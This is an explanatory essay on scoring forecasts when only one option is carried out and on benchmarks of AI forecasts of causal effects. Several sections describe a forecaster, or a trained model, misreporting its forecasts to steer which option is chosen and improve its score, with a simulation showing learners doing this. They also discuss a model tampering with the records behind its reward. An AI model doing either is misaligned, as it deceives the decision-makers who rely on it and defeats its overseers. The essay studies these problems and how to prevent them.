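- **No reaction to the wording.** Patients who have emergency surgery are in worse health than most, so a plain question about their death rate should get a much higher answer than the template would for a randomly chosen patient. If both answers are the same, the AI is probably ignoring the instruction.

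An AI can pass all these checks and still be wrong about what an option would do. It might correctly ignore the reasons for firing a CEO and then badly overestimate how well the replacement would perform. Finding that kind of error requires testing the AI on options whose effects researchers have already measured, for example in a randomised trial.

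## Scoring a forecast when only one option is carried out

An adviser that follows the template above gives a forecast for every option, but the decision-maker carries out only one, so the other forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. This loses evidence, and it can also reward dishonesty, because a forecaster whose report influences which option is chosen also influences which forecast is scored.

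### A lie that nobody can check

Suppose a forecaster believes that project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has a 10% chance. The decision-maker carries out whichever project has the higher reported chance of success and gives that forecast a Brier score, where lower is better.

If the forecaster honestly reports 60% for A and 10% for B, the decision-maker picks A, and the expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the forecaster reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the decision-maker picks B, and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The lie gives the forecaster a much better (lower) score but reduces the decision-maker's chance of success from 60% to 10%. Nobody can check the 5% forecast against an outcome because A is never carried out.

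The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule for any single question. But an honest forecaster who believes p expects a score of p(1 − p), which is lowest when p is near 0 or 1, so a project that will almost certainly fail is easy to forecast. Forecasters normally can't choose which question they are scored on, but here they can. With two projects, the lie improves the expected score whenever the two chances add up to less than 100%. Exaggerating B's chances wouldn't work as well, because the decision-maker would carry out B and score the exaggerated forecast. Reporting 61% for B would have an expected score of 0.35.

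The lab from the first section could have the same problem. With risks of 4% and 1%, a board whose w is 50 should release its model. The adviser expects a Brier score of 0.0384 if the board releases and 0.0099 if it delays. If the adviser reported an 8% risk for release, the board would delay, because release would appear to be worth 10 − 0.08 × 50 = 6 units, against 6.5 for delay. The adviser would seem cautious and appear to have an excellent record.

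Paying forecasters for improving on a market price can still reward false forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. If she reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't changed the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company invests in solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

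She doesn't need to dislike wind to do this. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives another example, in which a manager is hiring one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert who thinks the right figures are 70% and 80% can profit only if the manager hires A, so she has a reason to push the market's estimate for B below 70%. She has an incentive to promote whichever option she knows something new about.

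Othman and Sandholm first analyzed this problem in 2010, for a single expert advising someone who always picks the option that looks best. It differs from decision selection bias because it can happen even when no new information arrives after the forecast and everyone understands the question as causal.

### Giving every option a chance

If the decision-maker in a decision market always picks the option the market favours, a different scoring formula can't solve the problem. Two traders who disagree only about a rejected option expect the same payment for any given report, as with the payout rules in the previous section.

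Chen and colleagues' solution is to carry out every option with some positive probability and divide the score by that probability. If the decision-maker carries out option a with probability q(a), and the forecast for it has an expected Brier score of s(a), the forecaster's expected total is

Σ q(a) × s(a)/q(a) = Σ s(a)

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster expects the same total as if the decision-maker carried out every option and scored every forecast. Since each s(a) is lowest for an honest report, the forecaster gets the lowest expected total by reporting honestly on every option.

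Suppose the decision-maker gives the project with the higher report a 95% chance and the other a 5% chance. An honest forecaster in the first example can expect these scores:

| Report | Contribution from A | Contribution from B | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest: A 60%, B 10% | 0.95 × 0.24/0.95 = 0.24 | 0.05 × 0.09/0.05 = 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Lie: A 5%, B 10% | 0.05 × 0.5425/0.05 = 0.5425 | 0.95 × 0.09/0.95 = 0.09 | 0.6325 |

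The score of 0.5425 is the honest score of 0.24 plus a penalty of (0.05 − 0.6)² for the lie. Randomising without dividing would still favour the lie, because the decision-maker would rarely carry out A and expose it. The expected score would be 0.23 for honesty and 0.11 for the lie.

Chen and colleagues compare the method to marking an exam when there is time to mark only one question per student. If students know that the teaching assistant usually marks question 1, they will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by sometimes marking each of the other questions and giving those marks proportionally more weight.

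Forecasters don't need to know in advance how likely each option is to be chosen, as long as they trust that every option has some chance. The decision-maker can therefore look at the forecasts first and randomise more when the options are close. Choosing a project with a 58% forecast over one with a 60% forecast is only slightly worse, so the decision-maker might give it a 30% chance of being chosen, and give a project with a 10% forecast a 1% chance.

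The guarantee covers only forecasters who care solely about their expected score, and it covers each report separately. A trader who can trade several times may still mislead others to profit from correcting them later.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) applies the method to tradable securities. A security on A's success pays 1/q(A) dollars if the decision-maker carries out A and it succeeds. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the buyer gets no refund. If q(A) is 5%, the payout is $20, and a trader who gives A a 60% chance of success values the security at 0.05 × 0.6 × $20 = $0.60, so the price is again a forecast of A's success.

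Replacing the refund with a larger payout also removes the decision selection bias described in the previous section, if the probabilities depend only on the prices and the draw is random. News that makes an option more likely to go ahead reduces its payout in the same proportion, so a trader gains nothing by treating the choice as a clue. The trick coin would sell for its correct value of 59 cents.

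### What the randomness costs

The drawback is that the decision-maker sometimes chooses an option that looks like a mistake. Choosing B 5% of the time lowers the average chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. The loss grows with the number of options, since each must have some chance of being chosen. With ten alternatives at 1% each, the decision-maker passes over the favourite one time in ten.

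The decision-maker also has to carry out whichever option the draw selects. When it selects B even though A looks better, the decision-maker will be tempted to draw again. If forecasters expect a second draw, they lose their reason to be honest about B. Few people would want an AI lab to let a dice roll decide whether to release a model that its adviser considers dangerous. The lab can rule out unacceptable options beforehand, but then this method can't produce honest forecasts for them.

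Scores also become erratic. When q is 5%, the decision-maker multiplies each score by 20. The forecaster who lied about A will get a score of 0.9025/0.05 = 18.05 if the draw selects A and it succeeds. The scores are correct on average, but a few lucky or unlucky draws can dominate a forecaster's record. Evidence about unpopular options arrives slowly, since it takes about 2,000 decisions to resolve 100 forecasts for options with a 5% chance of being selected.

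If the scores are payments, the decision-maker's budget limits how unlikely any option can be. Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as any option's probability approaches zero. The expected payment stays the same, so a decision-maker who cares only about averages should make bad options as unlikely as the budget allows. For example, if the payment before dividing by the option's probability can reach $1,000 and the budget is $50,000, no option can have a probability below 2%.

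In government, random adoption would give every proposal on the list a chance of being adopted, so political fights could shift to which proposals get on the list. Hanson has suggested randomly rejecting some proposals but never randomly adopting any, because adopting bad ones could be very expensive. But the government would then still never adopt a proposal with a poor market forecast, so nobody would check the forecast of its effects.

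### Adding a few coin flips

Some advocates of futarchy hope to get most of the benefit by deciding only perhaps 5% of cases with a coin flip and leaving the payouts unchanged. The critics who proposed the bronze bull argue that this barely reduces the bias.

In that example, traders expected a market to approve the statue in 60% of good futures and 40% of bad ones. Call the first figure a. If a coin flip decides a share ε of cases, the figure becomes

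a′ = (1 − ε)a + ε/2

The gap between good and bad futures is 2a − 1, or 20 percentage points. Deciding a share ε of cases by coin flip shrinks the gap to (1 − ε)(2a − 1), which is still 19 points when ε is 5%. The market would price approval at 94.95 and rejection at 94.05, even though the statue would lower welfare by 1. Coin flips would have to decide half of all cases for the two prices to be equal.

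This is a good argument against adding a few coin flips to an ordinary conditional market. It doesn't support the critics' broader claim that no payout can both reveal what a policy would cause and let somebody act on the answer, because dividing the payout by q does both. With Wang and Pfeiffer's securities, approval would be worth 94 and rejection 95, and the government could follow the prices 95% of the time. The drawbacks are occasional bad choices and rare but huge payouts.

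### Buying the contract

The critics also consider a design in which officials decide 1% of cases by a coin flip and bets settle only in those cases. In the other 99%, bettors get a refund and officials may use the prices as advice. Since the coin flip carries no information about the options, the prices should be causal forecasts.

The weakness is that someone can influence the prices while hardly ever risking any money. Suppose two companies want a government contract, and officials choose the company with the higher price 80% of the time. The worse company buys up the bets that predict good results from hiring it. If the contract is worth B to the company, and it stands to lose L if its bets settle, its expected gain is

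(1 − ε)αB − εL/2

where ε is the share of cases that a coin flip decides and α is the chance that officials follow the price. The loss term is halved because the bets also depend on which company wins the flip. The company breaks even when

L = 2(1 − ε)αB/ε

With ε at 1% and α at 80%, L is about 158 times the value of the contract. That slightly overstates the danger, because the company would have won 20% of the other cases without manipulation. If we count only the improvement from 20% to 80%, L is still about 119 times the value of the contract.

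An honest trader could bet against the company, but would have to tie up a similar amount of money for a 0.5% chance that the bet settles. Government bonds would be a better investment unless the price was very wrong.

One reader proposes "lottery collateral" in reply to this objection. A provider sells claims that pay $1 only if the coin flip makes a particular bet count. With a 0.5% chance of paying, each claim is worth about half a cent. Traders use the claims as security for their bets, so a $100,000 bet ties up about $500. Honest traders could then match the company's 158 contracts' worth of bets for about 0.8 of one contract.

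The provider doesn't have to worry that buyers know more than it does, because nobody can predict a fair coin flip. It also doesn't need a full reserve for every claim. For example, if an organiser runs 1,000 markets and announces that exactly one, drawn by lot, will count, the same dollar can back a bet in all 1,000. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a related insurance scheme that moves the risk from the market's creator to a third party.

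Lottery collateral solves the problem of tied-up money. Simply letting traders bet on credit would not work, because many would default when a huge bet settled. Lottery collateral works much like dividing by q, because a small payment buys a large stake in a rare event. But the manipulator can buy the same cheap collateral, so the defence depends on enough informed traders noticing the false price and on a provider that can pay when the rare event happens.

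### Scoring against a substitute for the outcome

Decision-makers who refuse to randomise can score forecasts against something they will observe whichever option they choose. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, imagine a company that has two product lines and its own rough evidence about whether each will succeed. Forecasters predict this evidence before they see it. The company scores the forecasts against the evidence, combines the two and launches the product that looks better.

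In the paper's simulations, the evidence is favourable for 2/3 of the products that would succeed and 1/3 of those that would fail. A forecaster who gives a product a 60% chance of success should therefore predict favourable evidence with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 53%. For a product with a 10% chance, the figure is 37%. The company can convert these predictions back into chances of success. A forecaster can no longer hide a lie by getting the company to reject a product, because the score doesn't depend on whether the product is launched.

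The penalty for lying is weaker, though. An error of 30 percentage points about success becomes an error of 10 points about the evidence. Since the Brier penalty is the square of the error, it falls to a ninth. Noisier evidence would weaken the penalty further.

If the company has no evidence of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one adviser a share of the profits in return for revealing their evidence, and scoring everyone else against it. The company could also question two people separately and reward them for agreeing, using earlier questions to correct for people who always give the same answer. All three versions assume that different people's evidence is independent once we know whether the product would succeed. The last two also fail if forecasters collude with the people whose evidence they predict.

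For someone training a model by reward, the advantage is speed, since a pilot study or customer survey can provide a score in weeks. In the simulations, learners rewarded in this way came close to a statistical model that had everyone's information. But a model learns to predict whatever it is scored on. If customers in surveys always praise novelty and then buy the old product, the model will learn to predict the praise. (For a question about values, a trusted judge's verdict can serve as the substitute.)

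### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another forecast can also substitute for the missing outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays forecasters without using the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and add their own. After each report, the market has a fixed chance of closing, such as 5%, which would give an average of 20 reports. The organiser then treats the final report as the truth and pays earlier forecasters for how much closer they moved the forecast to it. The last few forecasters get a flat fee.

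The final forecaster knows everything that the earlier reports reveal, plus something new. An early forecaster who expects the others to be honest therefore expects the final report to move towards the truth, and does best by being honest too. The proof assumes a large pool of forecasters who share the same prior beliefs, update them perfectly, and have evidence that is independent of everyone else's given the outcome. Forecasters could all ignore their evidence and repeat the same number, but the market would then pay them nothing.

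Srinivasan and colleagues list the causal effects of policies among the method's uses. This is a considerable attraction because the organiser can ask directly what an option would cause, even if nobody will ever carry it out.

Training an AI this way is riskier. A builder could easily fill the market with 20 copies of the same model, but they would all have learned from the same data. Suppose every copy overestimates the benefit of replacing a CEO by 10 percentage points. The final copy will make the same mistake as the first, so they will all get good scores for it. Giving each copy different documents to read would help with missing evidence but not with mistakes they all learned in training. A builder should include other models or people and check the final forecasts against real outcomes where they exist.

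### Paying for the result

Chen and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who only wants to know which option is best can ask one expert for a recommendation, always follow it, and give the expert a share of the profit.

With a small change, this also produces an honest forecast for the recommended option. Suppose the expert recommends a project and reports a chance of success r. The decision-maker awards one point if the project succeeds and subtracts the Brier score. The expert gets 1 − (1 − r)² after a success and −r² after a failure. An honest expert who believes p expects

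p − p(1 − p) = p²

In the opening example, recommending A is worth 0.36 and recommending B is worth 0.01. The point for success outweighs the advantage B gets from being easier to forecast. This scoring rule belongs to a family that Chen and colleagues describe. Such rules exist whenever a convex function can represent the decision-maker's preferences, which is true of anyone who maximises expected value.

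The decision-maker never has to randomise, but the expert has no incentive to report accurately on the rejected options, so the decision-maker can't tell whether the choice was close. The method also covers only one expert. How to combine several experts and share credit among them is an open problem.

The method also makes the score depend on values again. To train a lab's adviser this way, developers must decide how many points to deduct for an incident, which means choosing w for every board that uses the adviser. They could train one model with many settings of w and tell it which one applies, but users would still get a recommendation without the forecasts behind it.

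Rewarding an AI model for results is also dangerous if the model can do more than give advice, because it can earn reward by interfering with how success is measured. Developers should therefore make sure the model can't affect the records that determine its reward.

### Experts with a stake in the decision

The forecasters discussed so far care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a forecaster who also benefits from a particular choice. For example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain looks likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

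Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mayor rents the hall if the reported chance of rain is above 30%, and that her renting it is worth 0.3 points to the forecaster. He believes the chance is 20%. Reporting 31% worsens his expected Brier score by (0.31 − 0.20)² = 0.0121, far less than the 0.3 he gains. Boutilier proposes a compensation rule that, combined with the forecaster's private benefit, acts as a proper score. The mayor could give him 0.3 points whenever she chooses the park, so that he has no reason to prefer either venue.

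The mayor has to know how much the forecaster stands to gain. If she pays him 0.3 but the hall is worth 0.35 to him, he still gains 0.05 by lying, before the penalty. The penalty for moving a report by d is d², so he will lie only if his true forecast is within √0.05, or about 22 percentage points, of the 30% cut-off. Multiplying the Brier penalty by ten would narrow this range to about 7 points. Boutilier proves general bounds of this kind and shows that the penalties need to be steep only near the cut-offs where a decision changes.

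The rule doesn't solve the problem of untaken options. The rain forecast avoids that problem because it can be checked wherever the mayor holds the ceremony.

A model can also have a stake in this sense if developers reward it for more than accuracy. For example, they might also reward it for users' approval, and users might approve more often after its forecasts lead them to release. The developers can measure the average difference in approval between the two decisions and subtract it from the reward. Preferences left over from earlier training are harder to correct because nobody knows their size.

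### Answers that nobody reads

A forecast can't influence a decision if nobody reads it. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed using this fact to train AI oracles, systems that only answer questions. A random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores that answer against what happened. The oracle gets a fixed reward for answers that people read, so it can't increase its reward by influencing readers.

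This stops a model from earning reward through self-fulfilling forecasts, such as a prediction of a bank run that causes one. It doesn't by itself resolve forecasts about the options not taken, but an organisation could do that by tossing a coin between the acceptable options whenever it hides an answer. In the opening example, the expected Brier score for a hidden answer would be (0.24 + 0.09)/2 = 0.165 for an honest forecaster and (0.5425 + 0.09)/2 = 0.316 for the liar. These scores don't need to be divided by q because the report doesn't affect the coin toss.

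Dynomight made a similar suggestion for markets in 2022. Organisers would collect proposals for a hundred randomised trials and let people bet on all of them. They would then run 5% of the trials, chosen at random. For the rest, they would refund the bets and use the market prices as forecasts.

Learning is slow under both designs because most forecasts never get a score. Hiding answers also works only if the model can't tell which ones people will read. The scored forecasts describe a world in which nobody has seen them, so if publishing a forecast would itself calm or frighten investors, the hidden cases won't show that effect.

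### What happens when a model learns from these scores

Training can produce a model that makes false reports if they earn more reward, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested this with simulated learners.

Their decision-maker had to choose one of two urns and wanted a red-type urn. Two-thirds of the balls are red in a red-type urn, and one-third in a blue-type urn. Learners drew balls from the urns, reported the chance that each urn was red-type, and adjusted their reports to earn more reward. In one set-up, the decision-maker chose the favourite urn 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time, and each score was divided by the probability of the choice made. The learners' reports became almost as accurate as the evidence allowed. The decision-maker still did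 a little worse than an ideal one because it sometimes chose the worse urn deliberately.

When the decision-maker always chose the urn with the higher reported chance, most single learners still became accurate. But after drawing a red ball from one urn, some learned to understate the other urn's chances, which made the decision-maker choose the urn they had evidence about. With three learners reporting in turn, the first learned to exaggerate the chances of both urns and earned most of the reward. The other two corrected the exaggeration, so the final reports were fairly accurate.

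Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that this kind of lying is hard to learn in small steps. The opening example shows why:

| Reported chance for A | Project carried out | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | A | 0.24 |
| 50% | A | 0.25 |
| 30% | A | 0.33 |
| 11% | A | 0.48 |
| 5% | B | 0.09 |

A learner that slightly misreports its forecast for A gets a worse score, and the score keeps getting worse as the misreport grows, until the decision switches to B. Training that only follows small improvements will therefore usually leave the report at 60%. This is only mildly reassuring, because the simulated learners were very simple, with twelve adjustable numbers each. A language model can produce very different answers to the same question, so it is more likely to find a misreport large enough to switch the decision. When two options are close, even a small misreport will change the decision.

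Developers can avoid this incentive by training the model on past decisions that people made without consulting it. Its forecasts can't have influenced those choices, so it can't raise its score by steering people away from an option. Decision selection bias remains, because people had reasons for choosing as they did. The incentive arises when people act on the model's forecasts and developers use the results to train it further.

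Developers could then choose an option at random and divide the reward by q, the option's probability of being chosen, but multiplying a few rewards by 20 makes training unstable. A common fix is to cap the multiplier, which brings back some of the incentive to lie. In the example where the less favoured project has a 5% chance, honesty still has the better expected score with a cap of 10 (0.285 against 0.361 for lying, where lower is better). With a cap of 5, lying has the better score (0.226 against 0.263 for honesty). Developers who need a cap should therefore raise the probability of drawing unlikely options.

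For a single decision with very high stakes, such as whether to build a reactor, randomising is unacceptable. The decision-maker can use an early indicator if there is one, and otherwise has to rely on the forecaster's record on smaller decisions.

| Method | Can the decision-maker always pick the favourite? | What it requires | Where it fits best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score only the option carried out | Yes | Forecasts that had no influence on the choice | Training on past decisions |
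| Randomise and divide by q | No | Options that are all acceptable, and a decision-maker who sticks to the draw | Frequent decisions with low stakes |
| Hide some answers and toss a coin | Yes, except when an answer is hidden | A model that can't tell which answers people will read | Further training of a model in regular use |
| Score against early evidence | Yes | Evidence that forecasters can't see or influence | Products and policies with pilot studies |
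| Score against the final forecaster | Yes | Many forecasters with independent evidence | Causal questions that no outcome can settle |
| Pay for the result of a recommendation | Yes | One adviser and an agreed outcome measure | Users who want a choice and can do without the forecasts |
| Compensate for a private stake | Yes | A known stake, and an outcome that resolves whatever the choice | Insiders who would gain from one of the options |

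## Testing an AI's forecasts of effects

The scoring methods above reward honest forecasting, but an honest forecaster can still be wrong about what an option would do. Anyone choosing an AI adviser would want to know how often it makes such errors before relying on it. AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the future, but researchers know much less about how well these systems predict the effects of decisions.

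### The record on questions that resolve

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI bots with ten professional forecasters. It picks the ten bots that scored best on questions the professionals didn't answer, then combines the forecasts within each group. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

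| Season | Bot team's score |
| --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals clearly won three of the first four seasons, but both 2026 results are too close to call. For the spring, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, based on 99 questions. Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots, since four of them beat every bot in the summer. Adding weaker bots to the bot team makes it worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

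Scott Alexander compared the bots with the Metaculus crowd in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In May 2026, general-purpose models without special forecasting software were approaching the accuracy of the crowd's combined forecast, which is less accurate than the professionals'. He assumed that the best specialised systems were nine months ahead of these models and estimated their score at about 31 on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for the professionals. The summer result suggests that his estimate for the bots was slightly too low.

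The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to bots and the public. According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of the site's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 cup, but only 54 entrants forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was 33rd among those too. A bot from the start-up Preseen came third. In the summer cup, an AI won for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover only about the next four months.

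ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

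Some AI forecasters have also got their accuracy from market prices they were shown. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to point this out, but the finding matters for advice on decisions because an option that nobody else is considering rarely has a market price to copy.

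### Accurate forecasts and bad advice

Suppose a project has a 52% chance of success under one manager and a 48% chance under another, and an AI swaps the two probabilities. Its expected Brier score is only 0.04² = 0.0016 worse than if it had reported the true probabilities, yet it recommends the wrong manager every time. Detecting the mistake with reasonable confidence would take about 2,500 resolved forecasts on questions like this one. An AI can therefore do very well in a forecasting tournament by getting the general level of each probability right while knowing almost nothing about what difference a choice makes.

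Habits that help in forecasting tournaments may even make this worse. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus reminds them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for forecasting whether a company will file for a stock market listing by March. But a decision-maker often asks about a deliberate break with the status quo, and a forecaster with this habit could underestimate its effects.

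There is little direct evidence on how well AIs answer conditional questions, and it is discouraging. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, another post by Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such questions about a year before the post and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, and the models have changed since the test. The institute is working on a better one.

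An AI that does well on conditional questions may still be unable to answer causal ones. Testing for this requires cases where somebody knows what happened under both options.

### Predicting randomised experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign participants to treatments at random, so the difference in average results between the treatments is the effect, apart from sampling noise. An AI that predicts this difference has made a causal forecast that researchers can check.

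*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4's forecasts against the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The experiments had about 105,000 participants and measured 476 effects, such as how much a message changed people's opinions. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as a range of simulated participants would, with and without each treatment, and took the difference as its prediction. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

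GPT-4 might have predicted some of these results correctly only because its training data included them, a problem called leakage. Hewitt and colleagues therefore looked separately at studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training ended. The correlation for those studies was 0.90, so leakage can't explain the result.

A high correlation is of limited use for decisions because it would stay the same if the AI doubled every predicted effect, and GPT-4's predictions were generally too large. In the AI lab example, doubling the predicted effect of a delay from 3 percentage points to 6 would lower the break-even w from 100 to 50, so a board whose w was 80 would delay when it should release.

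Passing this test shows that an AI can tell more persuasive messages from less persuasive ones, which would help a health department choose between two leaflets. It is weaker evidence that the AI can forecast the effects of firing a CEO, which depend on how investors, staff and competitors respond to each other over several years.

### Replaying a game with one change

Computer games allow a much more direct test, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and let it run again. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and go to war. The AI reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts, for example, how many cities a civilisation will have 30 or 210 turns later. The software generates new games for the test, so the results can't have leaked into public training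 data, as *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) points out.

Lee and colleagues tried two changes: switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. By their measure, knowing about the change helped all nine models on average, but only slightly. As a control, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 a meaningless condition, which barely affected its Brier score (0.165, compared with 0.169 without any condition). With the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. Lee and colleagues take the difference between the two conditions as a sign that the model was responding to the switch and not just to the conditional wording, but it is no evidence that the model responded correctly. They describe these trials as demonstrations, not as a full benchmark of causal forecasting.

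In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test on the same game, with 475 worlds and eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They made eleven kinds of changes, such as altering one civilisation's attitude to another or making disasters more frequent. For each change, they ran the game with it, without it, and with a placebo change that should make almost no difference.

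Their main score for the size of effects is

capture = 1 − Σ |predicted effect − actual effect| / Σ |actual effect|

where the sums run over all the quantities that the model predicted. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always says "no effect" scores 0. If a model gets every direction right but multiplies every effect by k, it scores 1 − |k − 1|. Doubling every effect is therefore no better than predicting none, and multiplying by 2.3 scores −0.3. The correlation between predicted and actual effects would be perfect in both cases.

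Most of the models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. But in the main setting, nine of the eleven had a capture score below −0.3, so they would have done better by forecasting no effect. Reloading a game changes some of its random events, and Li and colleagues estimate that even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the game would score only 0.39. This randomness limits how high a model can score, but a model can still score 0 by forecasting no effect, however random the game is.

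The models seem to have gone wrong by treating almost any change in the question as important, since they changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real change. Knowledge of the game helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, and study notes raised a smaller model's score by 0.24. An AI might therefore overreact less on subjects it knows well.

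Li and colleagues also found that the models that best predicted the ordinary course of a game weren't consistently the best at predicting the effects of changes to it. This is the clearest evidence so far that a good record on ordinary forecasts isn't enough to show that a model can forecast effects well. However, the game's players follow fixed rules, while real people adapt. Alexander argues that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting could still be similar in the real world, which is a reasonable guess that nobody has tested.

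A builder can use a placebo test on real decisions by having the AI forecast the effect of a change that should make almost no difference. For example, an AI that has forecast next year's profits could forecast them again on the assumption that the board meets on a Wednesday instead of a Tuesday. If this changes the forecast half as much as firing the CEO does, the AI's forecast of the effect of the firing isn't very reliable.

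### Policies with published results

Economists have measured the effects of many policies, some in randomised trials and others by comparing similar places with and without the policy. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collected 40 such findings and asked four models about them: GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, which gave 8,000 answers.

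He classed 13 findings as obvious, 6 as ambiguous and 21 as counter-intuitive. One counter-intuitive finding is that more parents collected their children late after daycare centres introduced fines for lateness, perhaps because the fine felt like a fee for extra childcare.

The overall accuracy of 79.6% is misleading because it combines two question formats. In 14 cases, models had to answer yes or no, and they were right 98.7% of the time. But the correct answer was "no" in at least 13 of these cases, so a model that always answered no would have scored at least 93%. The other 26 cases are a better test because models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. They were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-5.2 scored 94.3% on these cases and GPT-4.1 scored 51.7%.

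The prompt made a large difference. The table shows accuracy on the 26 three-way cases, averaged over the four models. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Prompt | All 26 cases | 8 counter-intuitive cases | 18 other cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 72% | 70% | 73% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53% | 65% | 48% |
| Think step by step | 93% | 84% | 97% |
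| List causes and confounders, then predict | 94% | 85% | 98% |
| Mention a false consensus that the policy had no effect | 34% | 42% | 31% |

He concludes that reasoning only partly overcomes a model's intuitions, because it helped less on the counter-intuitive cases. That may be true, but these data are weak evidence for it. Across all the prompts, the models were about as accurate on counter-intuitive cases (69%) as on obvious ones (68%). Accuracy was only 39% on the daycare fines and 38% on a finding that laws allowing people to carry concealed guns increase violent crime. It averaged about 79% on the other six counter-intuitive cases, which is higher than on the obvious ones. Researchers still dispute the finding about guns, as He acknowledges.

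The effects of the prompts are more useful to someone building an AI adviser. Asking the model for causes before an answer takes little effort and seems to help a lot. Telling the model that it is an expert made its forecasts worse, mostly because it predicted "no significant change" too often. The effect of the false consensus is a serious concern for anyone whose adviser uses news articles, since a confident but mistaken commentator could have the same effect.

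Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the eight counter-intuitive cases only slightly, from 69% to 71.9%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake.

Leakage is a much bigger problem here than in the survey experiments, because He chose findings prominent enough to be in the training data. He argues that the models weren't just recalling these findings, since they did no better on studies with more citations. But if nearly all the studies are well known, citation counts may be a poor guide to which ones a model can recall. The test is therefore more informative when a model fails. A model that gets the daycare fines wrong, even though they were probably in its training data, isn't ready to advise on fines. A correct answer could come from recall, so the model may still be unable to forecast the effects of the next policy. The test also covers only the direction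 of an effect, which was the easier part to forecast in Freeciv.

A cleaner test would use policy trials that have finished collecting data but have no published results. The AI would forecast the size of each effect, and the builder would record the forecasts before the results came out. This is slower than using old studies. Old studies can work if their results came out after the model's training ended and the builder keeps the AI from finding them online, including in news stories that mention them in passing.

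### Answers that have to fit together

Some mistakes in an AI's forecasts can be found without knowing the outcome, because the laws of probability limit which answers can be true together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure how much money a trader could make by betting against an AI's inconsistent answers. If the AI gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, the trader can sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one on each party, that pay $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues found that models with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores.

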